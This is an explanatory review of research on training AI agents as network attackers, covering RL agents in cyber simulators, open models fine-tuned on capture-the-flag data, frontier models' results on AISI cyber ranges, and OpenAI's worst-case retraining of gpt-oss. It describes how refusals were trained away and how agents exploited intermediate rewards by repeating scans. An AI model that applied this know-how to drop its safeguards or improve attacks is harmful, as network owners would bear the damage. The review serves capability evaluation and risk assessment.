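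DQN's drop is harder to explain, since its 12 numbers contained no addresses. Its scores on familiar addresses come from agents that trained and were tested on a single network, while the agents tested on new addresses had trained on five. This difference in training may account for some of the drop. Ondřej and colleagues also give slightly different figures for one DQN version in two places (2.5% and 3.1%), and their analysis of DQN's behaviour describes the other version as worse than random even on familiar addresses. The study is good evidence that these agents were unreliable, but weaker evidence that this was always because they had memorised addresses.

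The conceptual agent lost about 30 percentage points but still did best among the agents that learned by playing. It needed 331,000 training attempts, and when several machines fitted the same role, it had to pick one, usually at random. MAML reached 40% after 150 practice attempts on the new addresses. Reptile was given the same practice but had never learned to play consistently before then.

LLM-BERT succeeded about as often as before but took longer, with successful attacks averaging 29 steps instead of 13. The ReAct agent, which had not been trained on the game, won 250 of 263 attempts. In 12 of its 13 losses, it got stuck proposing invalid actions. It calls a large language model at every step, and the researchers didn't compare how much computing the agents used. They also changed only the addresses, tested on a single new range, and included no defender.

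### A network of 1,010 machines

Shaikh and colleagues tested RL agents and language-model agents against trained defenders in CAGE-4 and in Cyberwheel, a simulator that can represent much larger networks. Each agent was hierarchical, with a planner that chose a subgoal, such as a tactic and a part of the network, and an executor that chose the individual actions. The RL agents used trained policies for both roles, while the language-model agents used language models with no training on the task. Each agent made 200 attempts in each setting, and an attempt succeeded if the agent disrupted at least one machine.

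Every agent broke into at least one machine in every attempt. They differed in how often they then gained root access (full control of a machine) and how often they used it to cause disruption. The table shows the best RL agent in each setting and the two most successful language-model agents. Foundation-Sec is an 8-billion-parameter model with extra training on security, and gpt-oss is a pair of general models.

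| Setting | Agent | Gained root | Caused disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE-4 | RL | 81.5% | 78.5% |
| | Foundation-Sec | 96.0% | 18.0% |
| | gpt-oss | 100% | 2.0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 machines | RL | 89.0% | 81.0% |
| | Foundation-Sec | 85.0% | 50.5% |
| | gpt-oss | 55.0% | 33.5% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 machines | RL | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| | Foundation-Sec | 91.0% | 55.0% |
| | gpt-oss | 44.5% | 19.5% |

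Foundation-Sec overtook the RL agents on the larger network because they did far worse there, while it did about as well as on the smaller one. With 100 machines, it gained root almost as often as the best RL agent but caused disruption in only 59% of the attempts in which it had root, compared with 91% for RL. With 1,010 machines, the RL agents discovered dozens of machines but then stalled at gaining root. An agent can raise its rights on a machine it already controls, and both language-model agents did so on the same network, so distance doesn't explain the RL agents' failure.

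Shaikh and colleagues conclude that the RL agents never learned this step on the larger network, so their 0.0% reflects failed training rather than failed transfer from the smaller network. The researchers suggest that RL does best when rewards are frequent and language models do best when an attack requires knowledge the reward doesn't supply. That doesn't fully explain the result, because Cyberwheel awarded 20 points for gaining higher rights, whereas CAGE-4, where RL won easily, awarded nothing before disruption. Cyberwheel also gave smaller rewards for scanning and for discovering machines, and a network of 1,010 machines has many more to discover. The RL agents may have learned to collect these smaller rewards instead, but this remains a guess because the researchers didn't systematically test other rewards.

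In CAGE-4 the language models failed one step later. They had control of machines in nearly every attempt but rarely used it to do damage. This is likely because the RL agents had learned from the score what counts as disruption in this game, while the language models had only general knowledge and a description of the network.

RL's lead of 81.0% to 50.5% on the 100-machine network is less certain than it looks. The 81.0% came from the best of three RL agents, which differed in when the planner chose a new subgoal. The other two scored 62.5% and 51.0%. Each of these scores comes from a single trained policy, so the 200 attempts don't show how much the result would vary with repeated training. The choice of language model mattered even more, since DeepHat, another model specialised in security, caused no disruption in any setting.

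The hierarchy may also have contributed little. When the researchers scrambled the planner's subgoals in CAGE-4, the RL executor took exactly the same number of each kind of action as before.

### What should apply to language models

DDQN's failure suggests that language models need varied training networks too, because its encoder came from a language model and still treated a change of address as a change of network. A complete collapse seems less likely for a language model that chooses its own actions, since gpt-oss-120b won 95% of its attempts with no training on the game. Training on one network could still make such a model worse at unfamiliar ones, but it would start with much more skill than DQN did.

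Both kinds of agent need some early successes to learn from. In CAGE-4, gpt-oss caused disruption in 2% of attempts and Foundation-Sec in 18%. The lower figure is about the minimum pass rate that environment builders ask for, so RL could reinforce the step at which both models usually stall. DeepHat never caused disruption, so it would learn nothing from a reward for disruption alone. In NetSecGame, success is too frequent. At a 95% success rate, about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts would consist entirely of successes, leaving the model little to learn.

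Microsoft's safeguard probably applies least to language models. A small agent that has learned to choose "network discovery" can't act on a real network until someone writes software to turn that choice into commands. A language model can often write the commands itself, so if it learned in an abstract simulator which machines to attack and in what order, it might be able to apply that knowledge to real systems without added software. None of these experiments tested this, because none used RL to train a language model, but a simulator that was safe to publish for small agents in 2021 isn't necessarily as safe for language models.

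## Do open language models become better attackers after training on hacking tasks and networks?

Open-weight language models get better at single-machine hacking tasks after training on them. Published gains range from about 5 to 28 percentage points, and the largest came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not reinforcement learning (RL). There is much less evidence on whole networks, and it comes mainly from a student project that tested its attacker on the same network used for training.

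It's also unclear how much of any gain comes from better hacking skill. A model can score higher because it has learned new attacks, handles its tools better or refuses less often, and in most of the experiments the reported totals combine all three.

### Learning from other models' successes

CTF-Dojo's 658 challenges come from pwn.college, a teaching archive at Arizona State University, and first appeared in 50 competitions between 2011 and 2025. About 60% involve breaking a cipher or exploiting a flaw in a compiled program. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, researchers at Monash University and Amazon had two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt the challenges. They then trained smaller models to imitate the attempts that captured a flag.

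The large models often failed, so the researchers gave them hints from write-ups, the solutions that competitors publish after a contest. They found write-ups for 150 of the challenges and deleted the flags before using them as hints. This raised the average number of challenges a model solved from 168 to 217. Before training, the researchers removed the hints from the records so that the solutions looked unaided.

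Varying the environment also helped. Qwen3-Coder solved 211 challenges within four attempts when the software changed port numbers, file paths and other details between attempts, compared with 169 when the details stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to less overfitting, but Qwen3-Coder was not learning between attempts. A more likely reason, which they also mention, is that some of the automatically built challenges were faulty and a new configuration gave them another chance to work.

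The two models solved 274 challenges between them. The researchers kept at most two trajectories for each, 486 in all, and used them to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They then tested these models on 323 other challenges: 91 high-school tasks from InterCode-CTF, 192 university tasks from NYU CTF Bench and 40 professional tasks from Cybench. They had removed three training challenges that also appeared in the tests. The largest model's score rose from 20.3% to 31.9%.

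More than half of that 11.6-point gain came from the high-school tasks, where the score rose from 60.0% to 83.5%. The score rose from 4.7% to 10.4% on the university tasks and from 5.0% to 17.5% on the professional ones, or from two tasks to seven. The baseline is a little uncertain, because a graph in the same paper shows the untrained model at 22.0%, which would shrink the gain to 9.9 points.

DeepSeek-V3-0324, one of the two teachers, scored 30.3% on the same tests, so the trained model roughly caught up with it. The trained model did better than DeepSeek on the university tasks, about as well on the high-school ones and clearly worse on the professional ones (17.5% against 27.5%). Anyone could already download DeepSeek-V3-0324, so the training mostly put an existing ability into a model that is cheaper to run.

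A fine-tuned model can also outperform the model that generated its training data. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B, which is about twelve times the size of CTF-Dojo's largest model, on successful attempts by another open-weight model, GLM 5.2. They tested it on CyberGym, which gives the model a program's source code and a description of a known vulnerability. The model must then write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one. With an hour per task, fine-tuning raised Qwen's success rate from 29.6% to 58.1%, compared with 43.3% for GLM 5.2. Qwen may have done better because GLM 5.2 followed a written procedure when it generated the training data, and Qwen trained only on the successful attempts.

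This is the largest gain among the published results, but some of it may come from familiarity with the material, because the training and test tasks both draw on public records of vulnerabilities in open-source software. Training also took 256 GPUs (the processors that train and run such models), so most individuals could not use the method.

### Training without a running machine

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to simulate the terminal instead of running real machines. One copy of DeepSeek-V3-0324 was given a capture-the-flag challenge and typed commands, while a second copy acted as the terminal and made up the output. The second copy could see a competitor's write-up and the flag, which helped keep its replies consistent with the real solution, and it inserted a brief hint when the first copy got stuck.

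The team, which also built CTF-Dojo, started from 6,188 write-ups and excluded any competition whose challenges were used in the tests. They generated three attempts per write-up. Software discarded attempts that missed the flag or broke the format rules, and a language model checked the rest against the write-up. This left 9,464 attempts that passed the checks and were short enough to train on.

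The two projects fine-tuned the same Qwen3 models and used the same three collections of tests, so their average scores are fairly easy to compare. Each project measured the original models separately, so there are two baselines.

| Qwen3 model | Untrained (CTF-Dojo / Cyber-Zero) | After 486 real trajectories (CTF-Dojo) | After 9,464 synthetic trajectories (Cyber-Zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.2% / 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
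| 14B | 18.6% / 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32B | 20.3% / 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

The synthetic data produced better models at every size, though only by 1.5 points at the largest. (In the conference version, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) raised Cyber-Zero's largest gain from 11.4 points to 13.1.) The synthetic data also took about 19 times as many trajectories. CTF-Dojo presents this as evidence that real execution makes training data more efficient. That may be right, but Cyber-Zero's write-ups also cover 4,610 challenges, while CTF-Dojo's trajectories cover only 274, and repeated attempts at one challenge may teach a model less than attempts at different ones. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of real and synthetic attempts at the same challenges.

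A simulated terminal might accept a command that a real machine would reject, and nothing in the process runs the command to check. The resulting models still solved more challenges in real containers, so such mistakes can't have been common enough to spoil the training. For single-machine tasks, then, a developer with many write-ups can train a better attacker without a range and needs working environments only to test it.

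This would probably be harder to do with a network. In the three-machine office, the password the agent reads in a document has to work on the domain controller perhaps two hundred commands later and fail everywhere else. An emulated network handles this automatically. A language model simulating all three machines would have to keep track of every account, file and connection, including ones the write-up never mentions. Realistic ranges are therefore likely to matter more for long attacks than the table suggests, though nobody has published the same comparison for networks.

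### What reinforcement learning adds

All of these models learned by imitation. *Pentest-R1* is the best public test of whether RL works better, because it compares RL and SFT on the same data. Its base model was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it acts.

Training had two stages. In the offline stage, the researchers collected more than 500 walkthroughs of practice machines from sites such as Hack The Box and split them into about 14,000 steps. Each step contained a command, its result and a thought explaining the command, which another language model had written afterwards. The model being trained proposed four continuations at every step, and a program scored them against the expert's step. An identical command scored 1.0, and the right layout and step number added up to 0.8.

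In the online stage, the model attempted live tasks from InterCode-CTF, with up to eight turns per attempt. It received 1.0 for capturing the flag, gained 0.1 for each command that ran properly, and lost 0.1 for each faulty one. An attempt with eight working commands and no flag could therefore earn 0.8. This reward scheme is good for teaching a model to type valid commands, but it leaves a fairly small difference in reward between a failed attempt with valid commands and a successful one.

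The researchers tested on Cybench and on AutoPenBench, which has 33 tasks. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. They report percentages, but the numbers of tasks give a better sense of how small the tests were:

| Training | AutoPenBench (of 33) | Cybench (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| SFT on the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| RL on the walkthroughs | 3 | 5 |
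| RL on live tasks | 3 | 4 |
| RL on the walkthroughs, then on live tasks | 8 | 6 |

The full training raised the score on AutoPenBench from 3.0% to 24.2% and on Cybench from 7.5% to 15.0%. Across the two tests, the model solved ten more tasks out of 73, though a difference of one or two tasks between rows could easily be luck. The live training tasks came from a different collection than either test, so at least some of what the model learned carried over to unfamiliar tasks. The whole project ran on two GPUs.

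SFT brought no improvement in *Pentest-R1*, although it did for CTF-Dojo, probably because of the training data. CTF-Dojo's trajectories came from language models using the same tools that the trained models used later, and they included wrong turns and recoveries. The walkthroughs in *Pentest-R1* came from people who already knew the answer, with reasoning that a model inferred afterward. Training on them even reduced the share of intermediate steps that the model completed on AutoPenBench, from 29.7% to 23.7%. *Pentest-R1* shows that RL worked better than SFT on this particular material, not that it does so in general.

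Vecna Labs' *Open Trajectory Gym* (2026), an open-source training package, includes results for Qwen3.5-27B on Cybench. The model solved 5 of 40 tasks before training, 10 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on expert trajectories, and 14 after further reinforcement learning (RL) with live tools. Vecna Labs published these scores itself, and its instructions use the same list of Cybench tasks for the RL stage and the final test. The gain of four tasks after RL is therefore weak evidence that RL taught the model skills it could use on other tasks.

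The project's documentation also describes one of the tasks that the model solved only after SFT, in which a program encrypts whatever the user sends it. Before SFT, the model read the program's source code and seemed to understand the cipher, but it ran out of room for more text without writing a script to break it. After SFT, it wrote the script and recovered the flag. This is only one example, and the developer chose it, but it fits the developer's theory that open-weight models can often plan an attack and then fail to carry it out.

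The software's third stage rewrites the prompt without changing the model's weights. Vecna Labs says this does about 6% better than RL with far fewer attempts. If so, a developer could get some of the benefit of RL by writing better instructions. According to a programme entry for the talk by Brown and Prashant (2026), *Trajectory-Aware Post-Training of Open-Weight Models for Security Agents*, the resulting models do better on multi-stage benchmarks, while frontier models score 80% on isolated tasks but 0% on multi-stage operations. However, the scores Vecna Labs published are all for separate capture-the-flag tasks.

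He, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 papers in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* and are more optimistic about RL, concluding that it lets agents discover attack strategies that no human demonstrated. That is possible in principle, because RL reinforces anything that works. But a higher success rate isn't evidence that this happened, since *Pentest-R1*'s model could have solved its extra tasks with ordinary methods.

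The survey also lists trained systems with much higher scores. For example, xOffense uses a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and reached 72.72% on AutoPenBench, three times *Pentest-R1*'s score. However, xOffense divides the work among several agents, and how much this contributed is unclear from the score alone.

RL is probably worth the extra effort mainly when no stronger model can supply examples for SFT, or when the student already performs as well as its teacher. The public experiments provide little evidence about these cases because nearly all of them began with weak models.

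### Skill, tools or willingness

Suppose a model takes over the office network in 2% of attempts before training and 20% after. It may have learned to search a file server for passwords. It may already have been able to do that but kept typing commands in a format that its tools rejected. Or it may have refused to attack anyone's network in most attempts until training stopped the refusals.

Fewer rejected commands, fewer refusals, and new skill at working through a network would each make the model more useful to a criminal, but only the new skill gives a developer a strong reason to build a realistic cyber range. A developer can fix rejected commands with better software around the model, and can reduce refusals by training on almost any examples of compliance.

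A result from Zhuo and colleagues shows how large the effect of tools can be. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already specialised in fixing software bugs. Before this training, it solved none of the 91 high-school challenges, while a related general-purpose model of the same size solved 34.1%. After the same training, the bug-fixing model solved 46.2% and the general-purpose one 47.3%.

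It's hard to believe that the bug-fixing model knew nothing relevant to tasks that its close relative could often solve. More likely, it had grown so used to one set of tools that it couldn't operate another. If so, around 34 of its 46 points came from learning the new tools, and only the remaining 12 resemble the gain that the general model made. (The CTF-Dojo paper gives the general model's exact scores to Qwen2.5-Coder, the model from which the bug-fixing one started. If that label is correct, the comparison is even closer.)

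Changes to the surrounding software can produce gains of similar size without any training. Dos Santos credits his results on Game of Active Directory, the five-machine lab, to a harness that coordinates specialised agents and checks their findings. He reports that it did substantially better than a language model without that structure. Yang and colleagues found that their trained model's score also depended on how the agent handled a long history. The model scored 58.1% when the software summarised the history shortly before the model's memory filled up, 52.1% when the software kept everything, and 45.6% when it cut text off.

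Their written procedure instructed the teacher model to inspect the program, explore possible inputs with suitable analysis and testing tools, and validate the result before submitting it. Without the procedure, the teacher used the recommended exploration methods in only 4% of attempts and validated its evidence in almost none. With the procedure in its prompt, it did both nearly every time and scored 46.5% in 15 minutes per task, compared with 43.3% in an hour per task without it.

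The student model learned to follow a page-long procedure without having it in the prompt. Measuring how much the training added beyond those instructions would require the untrained Qwen model's score with the procedure in its prompt. The student beat its teacher by almost 12 points when only the teacher had the procedure, which suggests that the training added something more.

The improvement in *Pentest-R1* probably has mixed causes too. Training rewarded valid commands and correct formatting, so better tool use was bound to account for some of the gain. The trained model solved eight times as many AutoPenBench tasks as the base model but completed only slightly more of the intermediate steps (33.4% against 29.7%). It also used 31% less text on Cybench. The base model could apparently already do many of the steps, and training seems to have taught it to finish some attacks, although the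 count of intermediate steps misses any route to the flag that the benchmark didn't anticipate.

Refusals are the most difficult to assess, because a test that only checks for a flag scores a refusal the same as a failed attack. Vendors consider them an obstacle, and one launch post is titled *We post-trained a model that pen tests instead of refusing*. On capture-the-flag tasks, though, refusals were probably a minor factor. Before training, Qwen3-32B already solved 60% of the high-school challenges, so it can't have refused many of those. SFT on thousands of examples of compliance also didn't raise the score of *Pentest-R1*'s base model, as it should have if refusals had been holding the model back.

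A model that solves hacking puzzles might refuse the same work on a realistic cyber range, because an instruction to seize a company's domain controller looks like a crime, whereas an instruction to find a hidden string looks harmless. Reinforcement learning would quickly remove these refusals, since a refused attempt earns no reward, and the model's score would rise before it had learned any new techniques. Developers who want a worst-case estimate, as OpenAI did when it trained its gpt-oss models, have to address refusals as well as skill.

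A researcher could separate the three effects with a few extra measurements. The easiest is to count refusals and malformed commands before and after training. Giving the untrained model the best available harness and written instructions would show how much it could do without new weights. Training a control model on harmless tasks with the same tools would also help, because any gain the control shares can't be hacking skill. He and colleagues are right that, without such controls, a pass-or-fail score can't distinguish real reasoning from adaptation to a particular test environment.

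### From one machine to a network

The closest public experiment to training on a cyber range is a small 2026 course project at Stanford University. Two students built four vulnerable servers in containers to resemble a small company's network, then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker and a defender against each other. In each agent, a small neural network picked a machine and a tool, Qwen3.5-9B wrote the command, and real software executed it.

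The untrained attacker obtained login details in 5% of attempts and read a flag from an ordinary user's account in 2%. For the trained attacker, the rates were 71% and 21%, and it once gained full control of a server. That single success was 3% of its attempts, so it made at most about 40. The students trained each version only once and counted successes during training, on the only network the attacker ever saw.

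Intermediate rewards caused predictable problems. A bonus for valid commands led the attacker to scan the same machines repeatedly, and when it got a bonus for stolen logins, it stole them and stopped. It went further only after the students cut the bonus for valid commands, penalised repeated scans and removed the bonus for stolen logins. The trained attacker then got much further into the network than the untrained one but earned a lower average reward, because it gave up safe scans for attacks that usually failed.

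The students measured the share of commands that ran properly, which helps to separate skill from tool use. The attacker's share hardly changed (53% before training and 55% after), so better syntax doesn't explain its progress. The defender's share rose from 51% to 76%, which is a plain improvement in tool use. The attacker may still have learned a way through this particular network instead of a general skill. It came to rely on one database for logins, and another network might not have such a database.

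A training set of many networks would reduce that risk. Dreadnode's *Worlds* generates synthetic Active Directory networks for this purpose. According to Dreadnode's *Manifests*, the user chooses a size and a random seed, and the software produces a graph of connected machines, accounts, passwords and groups. A trajectory is a path through this graph towards a goal such as domain administrator rights. An algorithm or an agent can produce the path, which the developer can use for SFT or RL.

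The two kinds of path would probably teach different things. A path that an algorithm computes from the graph is likely to be efficient and may contain few of the failed logins and dead ends that an agent has to learn to recover from. What a model learns also depends on how the developer converts the paths. Dreadnode provides one ready-made conversion that keeps the tool calls and another that keeps only the conversation around them. A model trained on the output of the second would learn little about how to issue a command. These details come from the vendor's product documentation, which explains how to train on the networks but doesn't show that the training works.

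*RangeFactory* (2026) comes closer to real software. It has built 1,148 ranges from 287 attack chains by joining separate vulnerable containers, so an attacker has to break into several machines in turn. Agents that got through the first machine often failed to extend the attack to the rest. The project also offers 5,541 recorded trajectories, labelled by outcome, for future training research. Its ranges are still limited to linear chains of publicly known vulnerabilities, unlike the office break-in, which involved a stolen password.

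No known public study has run the important experiment of training a language model on one realistic multi-host range and testing it on a different one. *NASimJax* studies generalisation across networks of up to 40 machines, but in an abstract simulator. The language models that transferred their skill did so between single-machine tasks.

Even that kind of transfer may not extend to long attacks. He et al. cite a test in which agents write a working patch 82.3% of the time when that is their only task, but complete the full sequence of finding a vulnerability, demonstrating it and patching it only 7.6% of the time. A model that has become better at each step of an attack could still lose track of what it has found or choose the wrong machine to attack next.

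*RangeFactory*'s collection would be large enough for a first attempt at the missing experiment. A researcher could train on 200 of the chains and test on the other 87. They would need to divide the collection by chain, not by individual range, because each chain has four ranges on average and a random division would put near-copies of the training networks into the test. *How NOT to Train an Offensive Security AI Agent* (dvnci1452, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post about a very small, failed attempt to fine-tune an attack agent, gives the same advice about practice labs and also recommends running the untrained model on every lab. If the trained model did better on the 87 unfamiliar chains than an untrained one with equally good tools and no refusals, it would have learned something about attacking networks in general from practice on ranges.

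## How much of frontier models' hacking ability comes from practising attacks?

Nobody outside the large AI companies can say with much precision how much of frontier models' hacking ability comes from practising attacks. General improvement in coding, reasoning and persistence probably explains a good part of the progress so far, because OpenAI's models began to pass tests on whole networks before the company announced that it had directly trained a model to find vulnerabilities. It's less clear how much practice would add to a model that already handles long computer tasks well. OpenAI's published experiment on the effect of practice used a 2025 model that mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security.

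One explanation for frontier models' hacking ability is that attacking a network mostly takes skills that any good coding agent needs, such as reading code, running commands, noticing odd output and keeping track of findings over hundreds of steps. Another is that models became good at attacks because developers gave them attacks to practise. If general ability is enough, any company that builds a strong coding model also builds a capable attacker, even without a cyber range, but if practice adds a lot, developers with a realistic range have an advantage over those without one.

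### Progress on AISI's two ranges

The Last Ones is an AISI cyber range in which an agent attacks a corporate network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. In April 2026, AISI compared nine models on it, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison slightly favours the newer models, because GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 could use at most 10 million tokens per attempt, while every other model had at least some attempts with 100 million. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100 million limit.

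AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in the April tests, but the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, meaning a version saved at a different point in its development. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. The newer checkpoint's rise from three to six could be luck, since if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still have at least three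 more successes about 13% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that range before. AISI doesn't explain what Anthropic changed between the two checkpoints.

AISI measures longer-term trends on a separate set of self-contained hacking tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

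The collection has few tasks left that challenge these two models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI timed human experts on only just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

### Why a rising curve leaves the cause open

If hacking skill follows from general ability, the two should improve together, and they have. AISI calculates from data by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, that the length of software tasks models can complete doubled every 4.2 months, close to the 4.7 months for hacking tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar pattern over a longer period. Models went from completing apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025, while their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%.

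But practising attacks can also explain these curves, because developers may have added more hacking tasks to training in the same months as they added more coding tasks. Each new model may also differ from the last in size, training data and the software around it, so comparing two releases can't isolate the effect of any one change.

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 known vulnerabilities in widely used software. For each task, the model receives an input that triggers the vulnerability and has two hours to turn it into a working attack. Opus 4.6 succeeded by the intended route on 15 tasks and Mythos Preview on 157. A sudden jump in hacking skill like this doesn't necessarily come from special training.

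A modest improvement in general reliability could explain the jump from Opus 4.6's 1.7% success rate to Mythos Preview's 17.5%, because small gains at each step multiply over a long attack. If every attack took 32 equally difficult steps, raising the success rate per step from 88% to just under 95% would produce that jump, though real attacks vary in length and difficulty.

Mythos Preview also improved at much more than security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, to estimate that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. This broad improvement could explain the jump in hacking scores without extra security training, though it doesn't rule such training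 out.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI has given some support to both explanations. In December 2025, its *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* reported that general improvements "also translate to capability jumps in specialized domains such as cybersecurity". OpenAI saw sharp rises on its test of professional CTF challenges with three models from its Codex line of coding models, GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex.

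OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) attributes part of the most recent rise in hacking ability to compaction, which lets a model keep working coherently after it fills its context window, the text it can consider at once. Compaction helps with any long task, so this part of the gain did not come from learning new attacks.

Two months later, OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) that the new model was the first it had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". Finding vulnerabilities is only part of an attack, and OpenAI didn't describe the tasks or say how much training they took. Comparing the model with the previous Codex model gives some clues about the effect of this training. The table combines the launch figures with results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

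| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| CTF challenges, launch figures | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| Attacks on web applications (CVE-Bench) | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's network scenarios | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Vulnerability research, tested by Irregular | 75% | 72% |
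| Network attacks, tested by Irregular | 68% | 86% |

The CTF score rose by about 10 points, less than the rise on Terminal-Bench, where typical tasks include compiling code and setting up servers. General skill at the command line could explain the whole increase. In the system card, OpenAI reports no material change on professional CTFs, counting a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. OpenAI doesn't explain why the two results differ. If the launch figures count single attempts, the new model may be more reliable on challenges the old one already solved occasionally.

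The network scenarios support the practice explanation more strongly. GPT-5.3-Codex passed three that no earlier model in the comparison had passed. In one, it had to realise that an internal web server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it functioned and break into the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI supplied the exact memory addresses they needed. In another, it probed a network service and found a flaw. Both successes depended on finding vulnerabilities, the skill OpenAI had trained. The third scenario had a simple attack path but an unreliable connection, so it mainly required patience and recovery from errors.

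These results are noisy, though. OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds, and by that rule GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine scenarios, one more than its successor GPT-5.2-Codex.

In tests by the security lab Irregular, however, GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex on vulnerability research, the category closest to its new training. It also did worse than the general model GPT-5.2-Thinking, which scored 80%. Irregular ran the new model in OpenAI's own command-line tool and the older ones in a different harness, so a gap of a few points means little. But if direct training had greatly improved the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, these tests should have shown some improvement.

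Anthropic described Mythos Preview's security abilities as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", according to the blog post *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). The post adds that Anthropic did not explicitly train them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced the model as a general-purpose one that happened to be "strikingly capable" at security tasks.

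*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news summary, goes further than the quoted words support when it reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. Anthropic could have included some CTFs, or many repairs of security bugs, among the training tasks without specifically aiming to produce an attacker. To fix a bug that lets an attacker take over a program, a model often has to understand how the takeover works. A developer can honestly classify such a task as coding, even though it also teaches the model something about attacks.

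### Training for skill and training to refuse

A frontier model's hacking score, like those of the open models, depends on its willingness to attempt the task as well as its skill, and developers can train the two separately.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.2-Codex to help with security education but to refuse or redirect requests for working malware, stolen credentials and chained attacks. It saw no meaningful loss on its capability tests afterwards. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added controls outside the model. Its systems can send risky requests to the weaker GPT-5.2, and vetted security professionals can apply for fuller access, as OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* explains.

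Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block certain security tasks. Comparing the two on a cyber range would therefore measure the effect of the safeguards, not any difference in training for attacks.

For the same reason, it is harder to tell how much of a special "cyber" model's ability comes from practising attacks. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (April 2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was preparing a model similar to Mythos for a small group of companies. The Decoder later listed GPT-5.5-Cyber among the models in AISI's results, although AISI's text calls it GPT-5.5. A cyber version could have extra training in attacks, fewer refusals or both, so the name alone isn't evidence that OpenAI trained it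 on a range.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone could make it by retraining it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert staff, good RL software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They then retrained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b as that attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods.

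The researchers cut refusals to nearly zero by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. With some tuning, the model kept its score on a general science test. To improve its hacking skill, they used reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which were rated high-school level, university level or not rated. The challenges covered codebreaking, reverse engineering, web attacks and several other subjects. The model worked in a container with a command line and common penetration-testing tools.

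It could also browse the web, so it could have cheated by looking up solutions that competitors publish. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model list every site that held solutions or source code for the challenges, then blocked those sites. They also blocked any page that contained a challenge's flag or, with a few exceptions, its name. They saw no cheating through the browser.

The researchers used Cybench to decide when to stop training and saved the professional challenges for the final test. They also tested the model on five small emulated networks. In one, an online shop, the agent had to move between several machines and exploit a series of weaknesses. They rated this network medium difficulty and the other four easy.

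| Test | Change after training | Comparison with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs | Slight gain, within the margin of error | Below o3 |
| Five networks, no hints | None, 0% before and after | o3 also scored 0% |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for cybersecurity risk, so these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

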